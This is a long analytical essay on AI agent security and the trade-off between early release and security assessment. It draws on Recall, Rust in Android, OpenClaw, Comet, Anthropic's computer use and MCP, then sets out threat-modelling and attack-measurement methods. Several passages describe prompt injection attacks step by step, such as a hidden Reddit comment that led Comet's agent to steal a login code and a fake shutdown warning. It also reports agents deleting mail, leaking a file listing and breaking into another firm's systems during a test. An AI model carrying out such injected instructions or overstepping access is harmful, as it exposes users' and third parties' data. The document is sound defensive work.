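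The projects were also fairly small, with a median team of six people. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method with regular reviews and coaching developed at the institute where two of the researchers worked. Teams that review their work this carefully may avoid the conditions that make late fixes expensive. The study didn't separate serious defects from trivial ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation.

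The traditional claim looks weaker still for an agent that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can change the agent for every customer overnight without persuading anyone to install a patch, so a late fix may take about as much work as an early one.

Removing a feature or permission does get harder over time. In the Five Eyes agencies' procurement scenario, other agents come to depend on the one with too many permissions, so removing its access would break their work as well. Customers build habits and businesses around a feature, and some would rather accept the risk than lose the feature. Premise 3 is more convincing as a claim about dependence than as one about programmers' time.

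### Windows Recall

Microsoft's Recall shows how badly a feature can go wrong without a proper security assessment, and how hard it is to estimate the cost of fixing it late. Recall collects the kind of private data that makes a hijacked agent dangerous, although it isn't an agent itself because it takes no actions for the user.

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs, which were due to go on sale on 18 June. Recall would take screenshots at regular intervals and use AI on the computer to make them searchable, so that users could find anything they had seen. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) described the screenshots as encrypted and stored only on the user's computer.

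Security researchers obtained Recall before it went on sale. Kevin Beaumont found that it extracted the text from its screenshots and stored it in a database in the user's own folder. Tsai, in *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall*, quotes his finding that the text was unencrypted and that a program could read it without administrator rights. Willison (2024) quotes another test, in which Beaumont tried ordinary data-stealing malware. Microsoft's security software detected the malware, but the malware had already taken the data by the time the software's automatic response took effect. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted the database's contents.

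Malware on a PC could already steal files and saved passwords. Recall made this kind of theft much worse because malware could also take a record of nearly everything the owner had looked at, including messages from other people and documents the owner had never saved.

On 7 June, Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to set up Windows Hello, which checks the user's identity by face, fingerprint or PIN, and the computer would decrypt the snapshots only after that check. Microsoft also encrypted the search index. On 13 June, it withdrew Recall from the June launch and said Windows Insiders would get it first, "in the coming weeks". Microsoft (2024) later moved that release to October. The first Insiders received it on 22 November, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024).

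By then Microsoft had rebuilt the storage. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains that Recall now decrypts and searches the snapshots inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even an administrator can't read. The computer's security chip protects the encryption keys and ties them to the user's identity. Microsoft's own attack specialists spent months reviewing the design and trying to break it, and an outside firm reviewed it separately. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) gives the general release date as 25 April 2025, a little over ten months after the original date.

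In March 2026, Hagenah reported that he could still get the data out. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that he considered the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid". He therefore targeted the program that displays the snapshots, which runs outside the enclave. Once the user has signed in to Recall, his tool inserts code into that program and collects what the enclave has decrypted.

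Microsoft closed the report after a month of review, saying that Recall was behaving as its published design intended. That is partly fair, because a feature that shows people their old screenshots has to decrypt them, and Microsoft had disclosed in 2024 that the display program was outside the enclave and untrusted. But in the same description, Microsoft said the design would restrict malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, and Hagenah's tool does that. Microsoft seems to have accepted a risk that customers reading its announcements could easily have thought it had removed.

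Only part of the ten-month delay came from finding the flaws late, because Microsoft would have needed some of that time to build the enclave even if it had planned one from the start. Outsiders in effect carried out the assessment for Microsoft just before the launch, when there were no ordinary customers whose databases thieves could have copied. Had they started a month later, the consequences would have been much worse.

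Microsoft could also rebuild Recall's storage without giving up the feature. A developer who learns after release that outsiders can hijack its email assistant cannot do the same, because there is no known complete fix for prompt injection. The developer can remove web access, require approval for each message or accept the risk, and customers may object to any of these.

Early assessment can't fix a flaw that has no known repair, which weakens the case for it in one respect. It still lets the developer choose a narrower permission before anyone relies on the wider one. A customer whose assistant has only ever replied to existing conversations won't miss the ability to write to strangers as much as one who has used that ability every day for a year.

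### How many flaws an assessment finds

The value of an assessment depends on what it catches. Menzies and colleagues cite a 2001 estimate that reviews by other programmers can catch over half of the defects in software. In their own data, developers found and fixed 44 percent of the recorded defects before any coding began. These figures are encouraging, but they cover all defects, including spelling mistakes in comments, and nobody was trying to exploit them.

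An attacker may need only one flaw, so finding most of them may not be enough. Suppose an agent has three flaws that would each let an attacker steal the inbox, and an assessment has an independent 50 percent chance of finding each one. The assessment will find all three only one time in eight. Willison makes a similar objection to prompt injection filters. He argues that a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks is "effectively worthless" because an attacker will keep trying until something gets through.

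Fixing only some flaws is still useful, because fixing the ones that take little skill to exploit keeps out most thieves. Recall's database was easy to exploit, and anyone who asked where the text was stored and which programs could read it would have found the problem without sophisticated testing. Hijacking is harder to assess, given the Five Eyes agencies' doubts about current tests for agents, but a developer can tell without a test that an assistant with web access and an inbox has the lethal trifecta.

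A recent near miss at Google shows how testing and built-in limits can support each other. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes a flaw in image-handling code that could make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Android's memory manager places guard areas around large blocks of memory, so the error caused a visible crash instead of silently corrupting data. The crash helped the developers find and fix the flaw before any public release, although the crash reports didn't make the cause clear, which slowed them down. The guard areas would also have stopped an attacker from exploiting the flaw.

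### Android and the cost of waiting

Google's wider experience with Android is some of the best evidence that security needn't slow development. Many serious flaws in operating systems are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. In the older languages C and C++, programmers have to avoid these errors themselves. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could cause them, although programmers can bypass some of its checks by marking sections as "unsafe". Google has written a growing share of Android's new code in Rust.

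In 2025, memory-safety errors made up less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, according to Vander Stoep. The absolute number had also fallen, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), which suggests that the share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many of these vulnerabilities per line. Android's roughly five million lines of Rust had one known case, the near miss, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically for C and C++. A rate based on one case is uncertain, and researchers have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if the Rust code contained another 49, the rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

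Google also compared development speed in Rust and C++, using changes of similar size by its own Android developers, many of whom work in both languages. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Developers had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and teams may have chosen Rust for work that suited it, but the gap in rollbacks is large enough that Rust probably accounts for some of it.

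Little of this applies directly to agents. Google changed how its developers wrote code rather than holding features back for longer assessments, so the results support secure by design much more than they support waiting. Agents also have no equivalent of Rust's compiler to stop a language model from treating a stranger's email as an instruction. The benefits took time, since Android had very little Rust until 2023 and Vander Stoep partly credits the faster reviews to the team's growing expertise.

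The advantage of preventing a whole class of harm once, instead of looking for each instance of it, may carry over to AI agents. A developer who builds a reliable system for restricting an agent's file and network access can use it for every later feature. The first feature takes longer, but each one after that needs less testing because the system already limits the damage a hijacker could do.

While a feature is delayed, users go without something useful, and the developer can't learn from how they use it. In tests that Microsoft commissioned, people with Recall took up to 70 percent less time to find a presentation and start working on it again. Every month of delay withheld that benefit from people who would have used Recall safely. The commercial damage is harder to see. Microsoft says that Copilot+ PCs made up 15 percent of premium-priced laptops sold in the United States in the holiday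 quarter of 2024, when Recall was available only to Insiders. They might have sold better with Recall, but its absence didn't ruin the launch.

### When assessing first pays

A simple calculation brings the premises together. Let p be the chance that a feature has a serious flaw. Let H be the harm the flaw does before someone discovers it in use, and R the extra cost of repairing it late. If the developer releases the feature without an assessment, the expected loss is p × (H + R). An assessment that finds a share f of such flaws removes that share of the loss. If the assessment and the delay together cost C, assessing first pays when

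C < p × f × (H + R)

The table uses invented figures. The assessment and delay cost $1 million, and the chance of a serious flaw is 0.3. Except where the table shows other values, the assessment finds half of such flaws and late repair costs an extra $1 million.

| Case | Expected saving | Does assessing first pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 5 million dollars | 0.9 million | No |
| Harm of 10 million dollars | 1.65 million | Yes |
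| Harm of 10 million, but late repair costs nothing extra | 1.5 million | Yes |
| Harm of 10 million, but the assessment finds only a quarter of flaws | 0.83 million | No |

With these figures, assessing security first breaks even at a harm of about 5.7 million dollars. The long-disputed extra cost of fixing flaws late matters fairly little here, since removing it entirely lowers the saving by only 150,000 dollars. The quality of the assessment matters far more, because finding half as many flaws halves the saving. A developer with a poor test can spend a million dollars for little benefit.

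Prompt injection doesn't fit the formula neatly. Any agent that reads outside text has the weakness, so p is close to 1, and the developer can't remove it. It makes more sense to define f as the share of the harm that tighter limits would prevent. If limits designed before release would prevent half the harm, and the other costs stay the same, assessing first pays once the harm exceeds 1 million dollars. The estimate of H should account for the chance that anybody attacks, which Google's study suggests was low on the public web in early 2026. It should also account for attacks that go unnoticed for a long time, as an attack like ShadowLeak might.

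The formula also counts a loss the same whoever suffers it, but a company deciding whether to release a feature may give less weight to other people's losses. Suppose the harm is 10 million dollars, and two thirds of it falls on customers and on strangers whose messages were in the customers' inboxes. If the developer counts only its own third, the expected saving drops from 1.65 million dollars to 0.65 million, and it will skip an assessment that was worth the money overall. CISA's demand that software makers take responsibility for what happens to their customers is partly meant to correct this, but it doesn't cover the strangers.

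## Capability-first release and the reasons given for it

"Capability-first release" can mean releasing a feature without assessing its security, releasing it with a warning that leaves users to manage the risk, or deliberately releasing it early to learn about the dangers while the model is still too weak to do much harm. A company that ignores other people's losses has an obvious reason to release a feature as soon as it works. Developers also have better reasons, though how good they are depends on what the developer did before the release.

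A developer adding a send tool to the email assistant could skip the security tests, warn in the manual that a malicious email might take control of the assistant, or argue that the assistant still fails at most tasks, so now is the least harmful time to learn how people attack it. Real releases often mix these practices, and outsiders can't always tell which ones the developer followed.

### OpenClaw

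In November 2025, the programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw, the agent that later started deleting Summer Yue's mail. It is free and open-source, and takes requests through messaging apps. Fortune (2026) describes it sending emails, ordering concert tickets and making restaurant reservations.

Steinberger was open about the dangers of such broad access. According to Business Today (2026), his documentation stated that running an agent so close to the operating system had serious implications and listed prompt injection among the main risks. It also described an early accident in which a user casually asked the agent to list the files in his home directory, and the agent posted the whole list in a group chat.

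The default settings made the danger worse. Admin By Request, a security vendor, reports that a standard installation had authentication switched off, which left the gateway, the program that passes commands to the agent, open to anyone who could reach it. Even if the owner set a password, an attacker could make unlimited guesses. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) cites a count by Censys, a company that scans the internet, in which publicly reachable installations rose from roughly 1,000 to over 21,000 in under a week. Some of those installations presumably had a password.

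Keeping the gateway off the public internet didn't fully protect an owner either. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that took only one click to exploit. OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from a web link without checking it, connected to that address and sent the user's stored access token. A malicious website could collect the token, use it to connect to the gateway on the victim's machine, switch off the safety controls and run any command. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.1.29, shortly before the flaw became public on 3 February. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that an audit in late January had found 512 vulnerabilities.

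By then, criminals were also publishing malicious "skills", the small add-ons that users install to extend OpenClaw. Skills are shared on a public marketplace called ClawHub, where the only requirement for publishing was a week-old GitHub account. Admin By Request reports that the firm Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight, 335 of them from a single operation. Kaspersky describes skills that posed as trading bots or financial assistants and had professional-looking instructions. Users who followed them installed a program that stole their browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

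Google found that serious prompt injection was rare on the public web in early 2026, but its study of hidden instructions on web pages would not have detected the attacks on ClawHub. Criminals there did not need prompt injection because they could persuade people to install the malware themselves. The popular agent attracted organised crime within about three months.

SecurityWeek writes that nobody can fault OpenClaw's recent attempts to improve security, but that security failings have been the most consistent news about it. Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, and the project began moving to a foundation that OpenAI supports. Dragos, in *OpenClaw Security Guide*, counts 300 published security advisories since February. If the figure is right, it reflects both many flaws and a serious effort to find them.

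OpenClaw's warning clearly leaves the risk with the user. The software may also have been released without assessment. Anyone who checked who could connect to the gateway would have noticed the missing password, so either nobody checked or somebody accepted that anyone could connect. A lone programmer giving software away owes its users less than a company selling them a product, and many of them wanted the unrestricted agent he offered. But a warning helps only people who read it and know how to act on it, and it does nothing for the other members of the group chat. Requiring a password at installation would have protected even the owners who never opened the documentation.

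### Comet

In July 2025, Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. Within weeks, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that a stranger could take over a Comet user's Perplexity account through a comment on Reddit.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how they carried out the attack by hiding instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user opened the page and clicked the button to summarise it, Comet passed the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. The agent followed the hidden instructions and looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, then asked Perplexity for a one-time login code. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, read the code, and posted the address and code as a reply to the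 comment, where the attacker could read them and use them to log in.

Browsers have long prevented a page on one site from reading data on another. That protection doesn't help when an AI agent is using the browser, because the agent moves between sites with all the user's logins, as the user would.

Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity's fix two days later was incomplete, but by 13 August the flaw seemed to be gone. After publishing their account on 20 August, the researchers found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Two months later, their follow-up, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, reported more flaws in Comet and other AI browsers and called the problem systemic. Willison noted that it was unclear to him whether the vendors had fixed those flaws. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes more hidden-prompt attacks after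 Comet opened to the general public.

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before launch, but Comet looked untested for several months until the firm published *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). In the audit, in April 2025, the testers mapped how Comet's tools could move data between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They then built five exploits, each of which sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker when the user asked for a summary of a web page. In the simplest, the page claimed that its abuse-prevention system required the agent to copy out the text of a second page, which redirected to Gmail.

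Perplexity's security lead says the company closed these gaps before launch, and there's no particular reason to doubt him. But the Brave attack also began with a request for a summary and took data from Gmail. Perplexity seems to have stopped the attacks it had seen and left the underlying weakness in place, as one would expect if prompt injection has no complete fix.

The audit also shows how easily a test can miss a vulnerability. One exploit used a fake system warning that threatened the agent with shutdown, and the testers had accidentally misspelled several words in it. When they corrected the spelling, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had tested only the corrected version, they would have recorded Comet as safe from that attack.

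Perplexity met the weakest version of security before capability, and arguably a slightly stronger one, since it fixed what the testers found. But it didn't adopt a design that would keep the damage tolerable when the next attack got through. During a task, Comet could still move from a stranger's web page to the user's inbox without asking the user.

### Anthropic's computer use beta

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer. The model looks at a screenshot, works out how many pixels to move the cursor, and clicks or types. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* argues for releasing the feature at that point.

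The argument relies on Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, a scale that ties the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous it is. Anthropic checked whether computer use raised the risk of catastrophic harm and concluded that the model remained at Level 2, where its existing safeguards were enough. Future models might reach Level 3 or 4, and computer use could then make their risks worse. Anthropic judged it probably better to introduce the feature while the stakes were low, and start dealing with the problems then, than to introduce it first in a far more dangerous model.

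Claude was weak at computer use. It completed 14.9 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, compared with 7.7 percent for the next-best model and generally 70 to 75 percent for people. While Anthropic was recording its demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one long recording, and all the footage was lost. It also interrupted a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

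Anthropic also knew about prompt injection, and left much of the protection to developers using the beta. Willison (2024) quotes its advice to run the agent on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real one), keep sensitive data away from it, restrict its internet access and have a person supervise sensitive tasks. The company built classifiers to detect harmful misuse. With American elections two weeks away, it also monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media or registering web domains.

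This is a serious argument. Anthropic assessed the feature before releasing it and had a threshold for catastrophic risk, though it announced none for hijacking. The argument is strongest for catastrophic risk, because a model that fails 85 percent of ordinary office tasks is unlikely to carry out a complex cyberattack. Leaking a password takes far less skill, since opening a single web address can be enough. A low average score is therefore less reassuring about hijacking than about misuse.

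The case for early release also depends on the developer learning something it can apply before the stakes rise. Two years later, the record is mixed. Most models now resist plain hidden commands, but the disguised ones that Ye and colleagues tried still often work. Anthropic has tightened some defaults. Briefly's *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* reports that a later version blocks certain apps, such as trading platforms, unless the user allows them. It also reports that the safeguards are not absolute and that users should still avoid working with sensitive data, which is close to the advice of October 2024. The stakes have risen faster than the defences have improved, as models have become strong enough to break into another company's systems during a test, which OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

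Anthropic could reply, probably rightly, that the defences would be even worse if it had waited. The feature's small, technical audience also limited the harm. A developer who follows the same reasoning but gives a weak agent to millions of people, connected to their real inboxes, takes much more risk to learn the same lessons. Anthropic was more cautious with Claude in Chrome, its later browser agent, which it first released to a limited group.

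### The Model Context Protocol

Releasing a single product too early mostly affects its own users, but an omission from a standard such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, affects everyone who builds on it. Under the protocol, an agent connects to each tool or data source through a program called a server. Houlé, in *Announcing OAuth 2.1 support in the Grafbase MCP server*, points out that the first version had no framework for authentication or authorisation, so servers had no standard way to check who was connecting and what they were allowed to do.

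The Model Context Protocol (2025) added rules for authorisation on 26 March 2025. The rules are based on OAuth, an established system that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Under OAuth, an authorisation server issues tokens, and a resource server holds the data and accepts the tokens. The new rules required every tool server to do both jobs. Houlé, who was building such a server, describes this as a problem.

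In June, the developers of the Model Context Protocol changed the rules again so that a tool server only had to accept tokens and could leave issuing them to another service. They also required each token request to name the server the token was for, because otherwise a malicious server could obtain a token meant for a different server and use it there. In November, a year after the protocol's first release, they added a way for a server to ask for additional permissions as it needs them, so that users don't have to grant everything at the start.

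Anyone who wrote a server in the first few months had to invent some protection or go without, and then rework the server twice to keep up with the specification. A better specification also doesn't change servers already written and left running. The lack of specified protection mattered less for a server running on the user's own computer, which may have been what most early adopters had in mind, but the first version already included a method for connecting over the web.

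Publishing when Anthropic did had some advantages. The protocol spread quickly, and the people who built on it helped work out what the authorisation rules should be. Had Anthropic spent another seven months perfecting the rules alone, it might have kept the awkward March design, and other companies might have created several incompatible standards with gaps of their own. As a compromise, though, Anthropic could have published the protocol for local servers first and added web connections when there was a way to secure them.

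### How many developers publish safety tests

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what the developers of prominent agents tell the public about safety. To be included, a product had to be publicly available, act with little supervision, and have a large audience or a major company behind it. Thirty agents qualified by the end of 2025. Seven of the researchers used public documents to fill in 45 facts about each agent, then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only four companies offered substantive comments.

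| What the developer makes public | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card written for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report flaws | 18 |

In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a system and what it found. Many companies publish one for the underlying model, but Staufer and colleagues found that only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had one covering the agent. (Elsewhere in their paper, they count only two.) Testing the model alone doesn't cover what happens once somebody connects it to an inbox. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the indexed agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent.

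Staufer and colleagues counted what companies publish, so their figures don't show that five in six developers release agents without assessing them. For example, the index records no third-party testing for Comet, but Trail of Bits had tested it in April 2025 and hadn't published the results by the cutoff. Other developers may have unpublished tests too. The index also leaves out small projects, and OpenClaw became popular just after the index closed, so it doesn't cover the kind of agent that seems most likely to be released without an assessment.

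The figures show that customers usually can't find out about an agent's safety. In late 2025, someone choosing among these agents could compare capability scores for nine of them but safety results for only five.

### Why insecure products can win

This lack of information is part of an older explanation of why companies sell insecure software. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad security comes from bad incentives at least as much as from technical difficulty. His paper helped start the study of security economics.

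Anderson begins with the advantage of being first. Many software products become more valuable as more people use them, cost a lot to create but almost nothing to copy, and are inconvenient to switch away from. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, so companies benefit from entering early. Anderson considers "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such a market. A company trying to dominate also has to attract other developers to build on its product, and they dislike mandatory security because it makes their work harder. Whatever Anthropic's actual reasons were, the protocol's missing authorisation rules fit this pattern well, because a server with no access checks is easier to write.

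Anderson also argues that buyers can't tell how secure a product is. He borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof about a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will pay $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars are left, and once buyers realise this the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a developer that spends heavily on securing an email assistant can't charge more for it if customers can't tell it from a careless rival's.

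Independent testing should help with this, but Anderson distrusts tests that the seller pays for, because the seller can shop around for a lenient examiner. Trail of Bits was clearly not lenient with Comet, but the public learned of its findings only ten months later, when they were little help to anyone deciding whether to install the browser.

Finally, companies take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Anderson gives the example of cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. This suggests that putting the loss on the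 developer could make agents safer without necessarily making them much more expensive.

Anderson's account fits some agents better than others. The Model Context Protocol becomes more useful to each user as more tools support it, and 20 of the 30 agents in the index do. OpenClaw benefits from its marketplace of skills. An email assistant doesn't become more useful to its owner when other people use it, and she could switch to a competitor in an afternoon, at least until it has accumulated a year of notes about her habits. The developer of an ordinary assistant therefore gains less from being first than the developer of a platform, and has a weaker commercial excuse for hurrying.

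### Answering the case for early release

Even a developer with good incentives might want to release early, because real attackers find what testers miss. A calculation in Anderson's paper supports this. Suppose a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours looking can expect to find one. A defender who spends ten million hours will find about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so there's a 99 percent chance that the attacker's bug isn't among them. (Anderson gives the defender 100,000 bugs and a 10 percent chance of having found the attacker's, but his own assumptions lead to the lower figures, which make his point stronger.) No affordable amount of testing before release will fix this problem, and Comet is a real example of it. What one company's users discover can also protect other companies' users.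 Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

But a release also gives attackers more time, and users bear the harm from whatever the attackers find. Comet's users were lucky that the people who found the Reddit attack reported it. A developer can make many of the same discoveries through hired testers, a bug bounty or a small preview. And a developer learns nothing new from a public release about an obvious flaw, such as a gateway without a password.

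Anderson suggests two ways out of the defender's trap. Developers can find a single fix that removes many bugs at once, as Rust does for memory errors, or they can make the part that security depends on so small that testers can find nearly all of its bugs. Prompt injection has no such single fix, but a developer can write a small, ordinary program that decides where the assistant may send mail, and test it thoroughly.

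However, previews and bounties can't completely replace real attackers. Nobody would have published 335 fake skills for an agent with a few hundred testers. Some attacks appear only when they are profitable enough, so a developer will first encounter them after release, no matter how long it delays.

Users also lose time when a release is delayed. If an assistant would save 100,000 people ten minutes each working day, they lose about 350,000 hours for every month of delay. The press does not report those hours, so a company afraid of bad publicity will tend to give them too little weight.

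Often, though, the developer can hold back only the dangerous part. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs access to someone's email and every site she is logged in to just to summarise a Reddit discussion. They recommend putting powerful agent features in a separate mode that nobody could enter by accident. Perplexity could have released the summaries straight away and let the agent into Gmail only when the user asked, and most users would have lost very little. This wouldn't work for OpenClaw, because people wanted it for its ability to do almost anything. There is a fairly strong case for letting adults have OpenClaw if they understand the risk and keep other people's data out of it.

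The hardest argument to answer is that a cautious developer may lose its users to a careless one. If the first product released wins the market, a company that waits could leave everyone with a less secure product than the one it planned to release. Brave was still developing its own browsing agent when it found the flaws in Comet. Despite its warnings, OpenClaw attracted more than 100,000 developers within weeks, according to Adversa AI.

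Any company can make this argument, including a careless one, and it justifies an early release only if the company would actually make the product safer after winning. The risk of waiting is also easy to exaggerate. Microsoft delayed Recall for ten months and still sold plenty of the computers it was meant for. But Microsoft already had its customers, and a small company trying to win its first ones can't rely on that example. Legal duties that apply to everyone would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting, but the main ones in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act don't start until December 2027. Until then, a developer that delays a feature on its own may well lose business, particularly if customers can't see how the delay made the product safer.

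## Testing whether an attacker can hijack a new feature

A delay makes the email assistant safer only if its developer uses the time to find out what an attacker could do with the new feature. This work starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, how, and what they could gain. Without one, testers tend to try the attacks they already know.

### A threat model for the send tool

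Suppose the assistant can already read the user's email and open web pages, and its developer wants to add a tool that sends a message after the user approves it. The attacker is a stranger who knows nothing about the user except her email address.

| Part of the threat model | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Assets | Everything in the mailbox, including other people's messages and password-reset links, and the user's good name |
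| Sources of untrusted text | Incoming mail and attachments, older messages quoted in a thread, web pages, the assistant's own saved notes |
| Routes from text to action | Hidden text gets the assistant to forward mail, alter a draft, or save a note that it acts on later |
| Worst outcome | The attacker takes over her other accounts, or colleagues send him money because a message came from her real address |
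| Existing limits | Her approval of each message, and any daily cap that the mail service sets |

An attacker who can read a user's new mail can also get into accounts that the assistant never touches, because many websites email the account holder a reset link whenever anyone claims to have forgotten the password.

Developers can easily leave something off the list of untrusted sources. They might include mail from strangers but trust mail from colleagues, even though a colleague may forward a stranger's message or a criminal may have taken over the colleague's account. The assistant's saved notes belong on the list too, since an attacker can use an email to add one.

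The most direct attack is to hide text instructing the assistant to forward confidential mail to a stranger. With the new send tool, the user would see that message before it went out and would probably refuse it. A cleverer attacker would make a small change to a message she is expecting, which she is less likely to notice. If she has asked the assistant to send a customer an invoice, hidden text could get it to replace the account number in the draft, and she would approve the draft unless she checked the digits.

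The login that connects the assistant to the mailbox does not limit which emails it can send. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential can give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. The mail server will deliver a stolen contract just as it would a birthday greeting, because both arrive with her login.

### Meta's Rule of Two

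Before building any tests, the developer can compare the threat model with a simple rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on the lethal trifecta, recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. Meta says that an agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't act on its own, and that a person or some other reliable check should approve what it does.

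With the send tool, the email assistant has all three. It complies with the rule only while the user approves every message. It arguably broke the rule earlier, when it gained web access, because opening a page also communicates with the outside world.

Meta describes a very similar case, an imaginary "Email-Bot", and suggests several ways to remove a property. The bot could read only mail from trustworthy senders such as close friends, so that the attacker's text never reaches the model. It could run in a test environment with no real data. Or it could send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Limiting what it sends is the most practical option for a real inbox. An assistant that ignores strangers can't help someone who gets mail from new customers, and one confined to a test environment can't handle real mail at all.

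Limiting the recipients still leaves room for fraud. Suppose the assistant can write to anyone in the user's company without approval. A stranger's email contains hidden text that gets the assistant to tell the accounts department that a supplier has changed banks. A clerk receives the message from a colleague's real address and pays the next invoice into the attacker's account, though no private data has left the company. Meta offers trusted recipients as a way to comply, but a strict reader could object that sending any message changes state, so the assistant still had all three properties.

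Memory creates another gap, because the rule applies to one session at a time. In the morning, the assistant reads a stranger's email with its send tool switched off and saves a note that the accountant has a new address. In the afternoon, it reads no outside mail but sends the company's tax records to that address. Neither session seems to have more than two properties, yet the attacker gets the records. The developer can close this gap by treating saved notes as untrustworthy input, if the threat model includes them.

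Meta warns that an agent that follows the rule can still make mistakes, send spam, hold excessive privileges or give its user false information, and that a user may approve a warning without thinking. This last risk is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risks. The word fits when ordinary software blocks recipients, but not when the protection depends on a person's approval. A developer can use the rule to spot a dangerous design in a few minutes, but a feature that complies with it still needs testing.

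### What an attack success rate counts

Developers usually measure hijacking by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. Two teams can test the same agent and get very different rates, depending on how they set up the test and what they count.

To test the send tool, testers could use a copy of the mail program with a fake inbox and a send command that records messages without delivering them. They plant malicious text wherever a stranger could have put it, then give the assistant an ordinary task, such as answering the morning's email.

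The attacker's goal has to be specific enough to check. "Leak private data" is too vague, but ordinary software can easily check whether the assistant tried to send a particular login code to an outside address. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 describes a browser test in which a program inside the test environment verifies each successful attack.

Testers also have to decide when an attack counts as successful. The model might ask to send a malicious message that the simulated user then refuses to approve. If testers count only the messages that are sent, they may overestimate how well the assistant itself resists attacks, and a real user in a hurry might approve the message. It's safer to count the model's request as a successful attack and to test separately how often people catch such requests.

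The success rate also depends on what the testers divide by. An agent that never opens the malicious email can't fall for it, so a model that is bad at finding things could appear secure. Anthropic avoided this in its browser test by counting only attacks that the model had viewed. Testers can also count either attempts or scenarios, meaning the situations in which they try an attack. If they make ten attempts in each of ten scenarios, and one attempt works in each, the attacker succeeds in 10 percent of attempts but 100 percent of scenarios.

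Testers also need to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with its defences on and off, because an assistant can have an attack success rate of zero simply by refusing to open any mail. Suppose a filter cuts successful attacks from 20 percent to 2 percent, but blocks so many harmless emails that the assistant finishes 60 percent of its tasks instead of 90 percent. Many users would switch the filter off and lose its protection.

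Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an attack less often than the previous model and better balances robustness and false alarms. But Anthropic doesn't publish task-completion rates next to its attack success rates, so outsiders can't judge that balance.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

In 2024, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo, an environment for testing attacks on agents and defences against them. It includes ready-made attacks, and some defences do very well against these. For example, only 2 percent of AgentDojo's attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected commands.

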